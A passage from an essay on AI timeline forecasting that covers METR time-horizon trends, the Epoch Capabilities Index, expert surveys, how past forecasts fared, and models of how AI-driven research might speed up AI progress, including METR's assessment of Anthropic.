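| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

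The first five rows are METR's January estimates, which may differ slightly from its current ones because it corrected a statistical mistake in March. The last row is from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She made the forecast from biological anchors and now works at METR. She doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since the test has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of them are guesses.

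METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026, had a time horizon of about 16 hours. When it added the model to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model can do nearly every task on a test, the test contains few tasks of the length at which the model would fail half the time.

### Extending the line

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The extrapolation itself is simple. Getting from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes

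$$\log_2 \frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings},$$

which is about 12 months at the newest rate and 24 at the oldest. The same calculation gives dates for longer horizons:

| Horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | April 2028 | April 2030 |
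| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | November 2029 | May 2033 |

The starting point is uncertain too. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the newest rate.

Forecasters disagree about which row, if any, amounts to human-level ability. A model that could do any well-defined month-long programming task would be extremely useful, but most jobs also involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge that nobody has written down. One reader in the discussion of *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* therefore split the wait for AGI into two parts. From the trend, the reader calculated that models would reach a one-month horizon 23.8 months after the models of the time. The trend does not show how long it would take to get from there to AGI, and assuming two years gave a date in 2029.

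### Will the line bend?

One simple argument is that no finite horizon is enough for AGI. People can complete every task on METR's scale, so an AI at least as good as people at everything could complete tasks of any length, and its horizon would be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings must come faster at some point if AGI is to arrive.

METR didn't include a speed-up in progress in its forecast. In the discussion below *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, one of the researchers explained that such a forecast would have been too speculative for an academic paper, because it depends on whether progress speeds up by, say, 10% or 20% per doubling.

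That choice matters enormously. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take

$$\frac{3.6}{0.1} = 36 \text{ months},$$

and the horizon becomes infinite in March 2029. With 20%, it takes 18 months, until September 2027. With no speed-up, it never happens.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time to a working-month horizon | Time to an infinite horizon |
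|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.2 months | Never |
| 10% | 10.8 months | 36 months |
| 20% | 9.5 months | 18 months |

The three curves reach a working month within three months of each other, which is much less than the uncertainty about where Opus 4.6 belongs on the chart. Measurements up to a working month would hardly distinguish the curves.

So forecasters rely on what they think causes progress. Those who expect the trend to speed up usually point to AI accelerating AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that the company may already be progressing twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much, and she considers what would follow if such gains compounded. Others expected the trend to slow down because they thought developers had made fast progress since 2024 by greatly increasing the share of computation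 they spend on reinforcement learning, and developers can't keep increasing a share that is already large. The November estimate of 3.6 months shows no return to the seven-month rate so far.

METR found that steady doubling fitted its data on models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected a curve that levels off, because progress hadn't slowed and small changes in the data would have greatly changed the estimated ceiling.

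### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated from benchmark results and doesn't use how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI gives each model one ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply results rise as models get better. It chooses the values that best fit all the published results at once. This lets it compare models that were never run on the same benchmarks. If model A gets 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, and model B was run only on the hard one and got 50%, the index will put B above A.

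The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Five points is a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. (Lee's earlier figure for GPT-6 Astra was 166. Scores on an index of this kind can shift when Epoch AI adds results and fits it again.)

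If the trend continues, the best model will score about 188 on the index in November 2027. But an index point doesn't correspond to anything outside the index, and no score marks the level of an average adult or a professional. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes this as a trade-off of combining so many benchmarks. To get around the problem, some forecasters compare index scores with time horizons for models that have both, then use the relationship to convert newer index scores into time horizons. The converted horizons can be far longer than 16 hours, where METR has no reliable measurements to confirm them.

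Equal steps on either scale may also not represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts AI scores with temperature, where one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" may reflect the choice of scale as much as actual progress in AI.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task in METR's data is for AI and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty mostly rises with length, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. Difficulty could also level off or rise unusually steeply among longer tasks, and nobody can know this before writing those tasks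 and testing AI on them.

### The human times

METR couldn't get usable human completion times for every task. Nguyen and Fithian report that it used an expert's estimate instead for 29% of the tasks. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

These errors affect the horizons more than the trend. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by varying the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of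 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the extrapolated dates by about four months at the newest rate and eight at the oldest.

METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Many of them would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the official task lengths are too short. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

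The trend itself could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them. Recent models would get too little credit for completing them, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Saturation is harder to fix with statistics. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged early in the year that even the enlarged set of tasks was nearly exhausted. Adding month-long tasks is expensive, because finding out how long each one takes means paying several experts for a month each. METR has also begun using other kinds of tests. For example, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

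### Work that a program can't mark

Both scales depend heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers can use the same kind of checking to train models by reinforcement learning, so models may improve faster on these tasks than on others. Epoch AI found evidence of acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check.

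METR's November update included some work of that kind. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR does rate newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

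Slow feedback is one likely reason for the gap. If a model proposes a direction for a research group, the group may need a year to find out whether the proposal was good.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published results for six recent models that it had tested on its own staff's work and graded by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of them met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which seriously limits their ability to improve a draft by checking it.

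The gap looks far larger in Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. Ramez Naam estimates that on 1 September 2026 the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours, based on the conversion from Epoch AI's index. This is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, so those estimates must be about

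$$\frac{26.7 \times 60}{133} \approx 12 \text{ minutes} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{26.7 \times 60}{177} \approx 9 \text{ minutes}.$$

A factor of 133 is about seven doublings. Even if the horizon for real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would take about two years to reach the benchmark's current level. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than that from June to October.

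Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the difference in ability. He discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of employees' requests are impossible, or too vague for anybody to carry out, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% are, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be better at such work. Still, a company that wants to hand over a whole job has to deal with vague requests too, and Epoch AI's hand-graded test also suggests a difference in the same direction.

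METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks that a program can check, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

### A child's age on these scales

METR hasn't timed models against ten-year-olds, but most children would presumably fail nearly all of its tasks because they haven't learned to program. GPT-4, with its horizon of three and a half minutes, might well do better. Yet a ten-year-old can spend three weekends building a go-kart, remember what went wrong the day before, and change the plan. METR's tasks would not measure this ability, because they test what software professionals already know how to do.

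A developmental AI with a ten-year-old's knowledge would therefore start near the bottom of the chart, perhaps alongside models from 2023. We couldn't infer from this that it was more than three years behind the best models, because the doubling time of 3.6 months describes a series of models and doesn't apply to a single machine as it develops. If Byrnes is right about such machines, it might climb the whole chart within weeks, or it might stay where it was.

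Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method would work with task labels other than human time. A developer could label each task with the age at which half of children can do it, fit the same curve, and find the age label at which the machine succeeds half the time. This is Binet's mental age with better statistics. The developer can also check the result, since the age is meaningful only if the machine succeeds at most tasks that younger children can do and fails at most tasks that only older children can do.

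A developmental AI that progressed as a child does would pass this check because its curve would fall steeply around age ten. Gemini 3 Pro would probably fail. It scored far higher on college questions than on BabyVision, so its curve might be nearly flat or even rise with age. The formula would still produce an age for such a model, but the developer should not publish that age.

The time people take to complete a task can't measure superintelligence any better than age equivalents can, because nobody can time a person on a problem that no person has solved.

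## Forecasts from expert surveys and forecasting panels

No benchmark score corresponds to adult-level ability, so anyone who extends a trend line still has to judge where on the line that level lies. Surveys combine many people's judgements of this kind into one date. Some surveys have also included a question about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is the interval in premise 4.

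### From individual answers to one date

Respondents usually give three points instead of a single date. Some name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, and others give their probabilities for three fixed years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how the analyst then fits a smooth probability curve to each person's points and combines all the curves into one, which requires judgement calls at both steps.

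A respondent might give a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 35% within forty. The date when the chance reaches 50% then depends on the curve the analyst chooses, because the respondent didn't give one. A curve that continues at its last rate reaches 50% after sixty years, while one that flattens out at 45% never reaches it.

The method of combining the curves matters too. Suppose three people each expect the same chance of success every year, with even odds after 5, 30 and 40 years. The middle answer is 30 years. If the analyst averages the three curves instead, the combined chance reaches 50% when

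$$\frac{(1-2^{-t/5}) + (1-2^{-t/30}) + (1-2^{-t/40})}{3} = \frac{1}{2},$$

which is after about 17 years. By then the first person is 91% sure that it has happened, and the other two are at 33% and 26%. One confident optimist has brought the group's date forward by 13 years.

### Early polls, and a question about superintelligence

Researchers have been answering such questions for over fifty years. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show intelligence "at adult human level". 1% chose ten years, 17% chose twenty, and 25% chose more than fifty. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of the 123 people who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% expected it to take more than fifty years.

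In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, assuming no major disruption held back science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean answer for a 50% chance was 2081, because a few people gave very late years. These figures exclude people who answered "never", as seven did for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date.

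Müller and Bostrom then asked how soon after human-level AI there would be AI that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. AI Impacts asked researchers a version of the question in 2023. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports median answers of 10% within two years and 60% within thirty, based on 282 responses.

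If the chance is the same every year, a 10% chance within two years means even odds after about 13 years, a 75% chance within thirty years means even odds after 15, and a 60% chance within thirty means even odds after 23. So a typical respondent accepted something like premise 4, but gave only a 10% chance that the transition would happen within the two years Byrnes allows. The answers varied widely by group. For the thirty-year period, the median was 90% among people who had attended AGI conferences and 50% among the most-cited AI researchers, only 29 of whom replied.

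### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of this kind, polling people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. They asked others when it would be possible to build machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and that combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

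The 69-year gap between the forecasts for every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) is hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Respondents must have imagined different things for the two questions. "Every task" may suggest a list of tests, while "every occupation" may bring to mind a particular nurse or judge, including the awkward parts of the job that nobody would put on a test. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would use the machines, although the question was only about whether anyone could build them.

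An "adult-level" forecast can therefore shift by decades depending on whether the question asks about tasks adults can do or the jobs they hold. This could easily create a false gap between child-level and adult-level AI. Ten-year-olds don't have occupations, so a forecaster would naturally define their level by tasks, but might then define the adult level by jobs. The adult date would be much later even if one machine would meet both definitions in the same year.

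Sarma and colleagues report that a question's wording can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 survey, which AI Impacts had run fourteen months before. The questions were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so wording can't explain the change. Respondents in 2023 came from six conferences and journals instead of two, which may account for some of it. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys and probably changed many people's minds.

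About 15% of the people invited in 2023 took part, and one reader of AI Impacts' summary worried that they might differ from those who didn't. If half of those who took part expect human-level AI before 2050, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%. The two groups would have to differ enormously for the share to be near either end, but a bias of several years in the median would be hard to rule out. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust the method is.

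AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in 2026. It mainly found that researchers expected advanced AI sooner than before. The survey also asked when AI would solve an unsolved math problem like those on the Millennium Prize list. The median answer was about 2054, but Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

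The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel repeatedly to see whether people change their minds. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting political and economic events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May.

To meet the milestone, a commercially available AI system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. It could cost at most five times as much as the human labour. Panellists forecast the milestone indirectly, by estimating the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year in which this would happen if it happened at all.

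The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

People who quote the 2050 date often drop the condition. With the condition included, an expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%.$$

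The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if that probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

### Why other forecasts say a few years

Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, more than twenty years before the panel expects AGI. Both forecasts can be right, because the panel's milestone covers all non-physical occupations, not just AI research. If AI outperformed top professionals in 99 out of 100 such occupations by 2030 but took until 2050 to master the last, the panel's milestone would be reached in 2050.

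The main disagreement is about what would happen between those dates. People who think automated researchers would quickly make AI better at everything else would expect the hundredth job to follow soon after the first. But if each job has its own obstacles, such as missing data or slow feedback, the hundredth could take decades even if the 2027 date is right.

Where people work seems to influence which view they take. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much of their own work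 those models already do. They also work for businesses whose value depends on fast progress, and people who expected little from AI would be less likely to join.

Sarma and colleagues note that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all the questions in the panel's first report, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

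The panel also answered before most of the big mathematical results of 2026. Its members may have changed their dates since, though their forecasts had changed little in the previous nine months. On a ten-level scale of AI's impact by 2040, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the average expert forecast had risen from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Forecasts that were too slow

It is too early to check forecasts for 2050, but the dates of many short-term forecasts have passed. Benjamin Todd, a writer who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, has compared forecasts by several groups with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and Todd says he did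 too.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | \$90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | \$100 billion by July 2026 |

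Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panellist missed by even more. He blames part of his own error on adding when he should have multiplied. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another 2 points every six months will predict 12% after two more years, but if the score keeps doubling it will be 64%. (The doubling has to stop before 100%, of course.)

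AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

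Some forecasts were out of date almost immediately. In May 2026, while the panel was still answering, METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview that was already close to the median panellist's forecast for the end of the year.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher figure in case progress was speeding up. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for a new model, so her 24-hour forecast allowed for only one more doubling in the remaining ten months. In March, she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

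Cotra works at METR and knew its data well. The new model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and she no longer believed that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. METR's test can't reliably measure a 100-hour horizon, so her new guess may never be properly checked.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Other predictions failed in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven well-known ones, of which five had come due by September 2026. Four of the five had failed:

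- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so people should stop training them.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.

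The success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Only one of the five predictions was correct, but this is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to be extreme. Language models did part of the checking.

The milestones are a bigger problem. Hinton predicted how well AI would read scans, but the site judges his prediction by how many radiologists have jobs. Their number in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, so his career advice was clearly bad. That doesn't show he was equally wrong about the technology, since AI could become excellent at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring people for the rest of the job. "Smarter than any human" is even vaguer. By the end of 2025, AI could beat nearly everyone at competition mathematics but still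 couldn't remember the previous day's conversation without help. Altman didn't say how much work an agent had to do to count as having joined the workforce.

The *AI 2027* scenario is a better test because it contains many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a development the scenario predicts in a year would take 16 months. Todd found a similar pattern for company leaders, whose six-month predictions tended to come true in six to eighteen months.

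Careful forecasters have also sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that AI might reach an eight-hour time horizon by about August 2025. That month, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate. The model that passed eight hours came out six months later.

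People mostly underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how soon it would replace workers. Revenue was an exception to this pattern, growing faster than superforecasters expected. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

### From eighteen months of benchmarks to 2050

Does a panel that was too slow on benchmarks also have its AGI date too late? The number of misses makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a well-calibrated panel gives median forecasts for five benchmarks. If the results were independent, all five would come in above the median only

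$$\frac{1}{2^5} \approx 3\%$$

of the time. But benchmark scores tend to rise together. If one cause drove all five, the chance would be close to 50%, and a single surprise would look like five. Todd's explanation of his own misses is mainly of this kind. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and it did last.

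Even so, forecasters who expected slower progress should bring their dates forward somewhat. The panel's median forecast of 2050 was 24 years away when the panel gave it. If AI is advancing twice as fast as the members assumed, the wait shrinks to 12 years and the date becomes 2038. For the date to be 2030, AI would have to be advancing six times as fast.

Errors of that size have happened. In August 2025 Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and AI reached 94% about 13 months later, roughly a quarter of the time he had allowed. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to take about 29 years to solve a famous mathematical problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after 23 months, about 15 times faster.

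But those examples come from mathematics, where a program can check the answers and AI has improved especially quickly. The panel's definition of AGI includes every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the one AI takes longest to master. To find out whether forecasters are also too pessimistic about the occupations that take AI longer, somebody would have to collect dated forecasts about them, such as when an AI will manage a school's timetable and handle parents' complaints for a year as well as a good administrator. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a basic weakness of the field.

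Almost no forecasts of AGI itself can be scored for accuracy yet. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022. It didn't arrive by then, but a 10% forecast implies a 90% chance that it wouldn't.

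## From human-level AI to superintelligence

The typical respondent in the surveys thought that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take more than ten years, which is roughly what premise 4 claims. Respondents gave those answers in 2012, 2013 and 2023, when people still did nearly all AI research. The main argument for a shorter takeoff is that AI will take over that research, so each improvement in AI will speed up the next. (Byrnes expects a short takeoff even without this feedback.)

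### When feedback speeds progress up

Nick Bostrom's formula, in which the speed of improvement is effort divided by difficulty, is enough for a simple model. Suppose AIs already do all of a company's research, and they take a year to double the efficiency of their own algorithms. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the effort doubles. But the AIs have used up the easiest ideas. If the second doubling is 1.6 times as hard as the first, it takes

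$$12 \times \frac{1.6}{2} = 9.6 \text{ months}.$$

If the difficulty keeps rising at that rate, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Other rates give very different results:

| Each doubling is harder by a factor of | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 9.6 months | 4.9 months | Speeds up |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | Stays steady |
| 2.5 | 15 months | 29 months | Slows down |

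So research can speed up even as it gets harder, as long as effort grows more than difficulty does. In the model, a factor of 1.6 gives an infinite number of doublings within five years. In practice the doublings would have to stop, because no algorithm can be infinitely efficient.

Feedback is hard to notice while people do most of the work. Suppose the company's human researchers contribute ten units of effort, its AIs contribute one, and the number of humans never changes. Difficulty rises 1.6-fold with each doubling, as in the first row. The first doubling takes 12 months, the second 18 and the fifth 33, because doubling the AIs' small contribution barely raises the total. By then the AIs are doing most of the research, and the doublings start to get shorter. The ninth takes 21 months. A forecaster who had seen only the first four would probably conclude that progress was running out.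 (Real companies have avoided the early slowdown by hiring more people and buying more chips.)

### Chips, experiments and judgement

Researchers also need computers on which to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt for the speed of software progress:

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{computing power}^{0.45}.$$

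Labour includes work by people and AIs, and computing power means the chips that run their experiments. If a company doubles its labour without adding chips, progress speeds up by a factor of $2^{0.55} \approx 1.46$ instead of 2. In the example where each doubling is 1.6 times as hard as the last, the second doubling would then take 13.1 months instead of 9.6, and the feedback would fade.

The company could restore the feedback by also doubling its chips each time. But it would have to do so after 12 months, then after another 9.6, then after another 7.7, and nobody can build factories and power stations at an ever-increasing rate. More efficient algorithms also mean that many experiments need less computing power, so a fixed supply of chips may have a milder effect than this.

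By the same formula, a company with a fixed supply of chips needs 3.5 times as much labour to double its speed. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the example of the physicists at Los Alamos, who wouldn't have built an atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast, because they also had to wait for the uranium and plutonium.

Training also takes time. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the AI Futures Project's forecasting model so that a better algorithm has an effect only after a company has trained a new AI with it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

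Good judgement about which experiments to run, or "research taste", can partly make up for a shortage of chips. If a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month and 5 of them produce something useful, a researcher who chooses twice as well will get 10 useful results from the same chips. But Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that research taste is one of AI's weaker areas.

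Most evidence about AI's help with research therefore comes from coding, which is easier to measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this meant for research as a whole. If coding and everything else each count for half of the job, and only coding has changed, output rises by a factor of

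$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

METR also ran an experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. However, this was a pilot with a single task, in which participants could easily check whether an idea worked by timing the script.

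### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether feedback has begun at a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it let the team use its models for free.

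METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the scores in other ways, and about 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier numbers were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

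Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback), points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading. Including the latest of them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

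### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time of its visit, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other causes probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation.

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found to models that reason at length, and a new method like that can speed up progress without any feedback. This explanation is less convincing for METR's finding, because METR's comparison period runs to October 2025 and so already includes the first reasoning models.

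Tadepalli makes a better objection, which is that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, separate from those used to train its finished models. Counting those extra chips as a cause reduces AI's share to less than half. This argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the company's records could show that it acted differently. But if Tadepalli is right, a company that couldn't get more chips would see much less acceleration from the same AI.

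METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon. So in late 2026 the feedback still depended on people, who chose what to work on and which of the AI's results to trust.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't verify that finding without the missing details. METR described much of the hidden evidence as open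 to several interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

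### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

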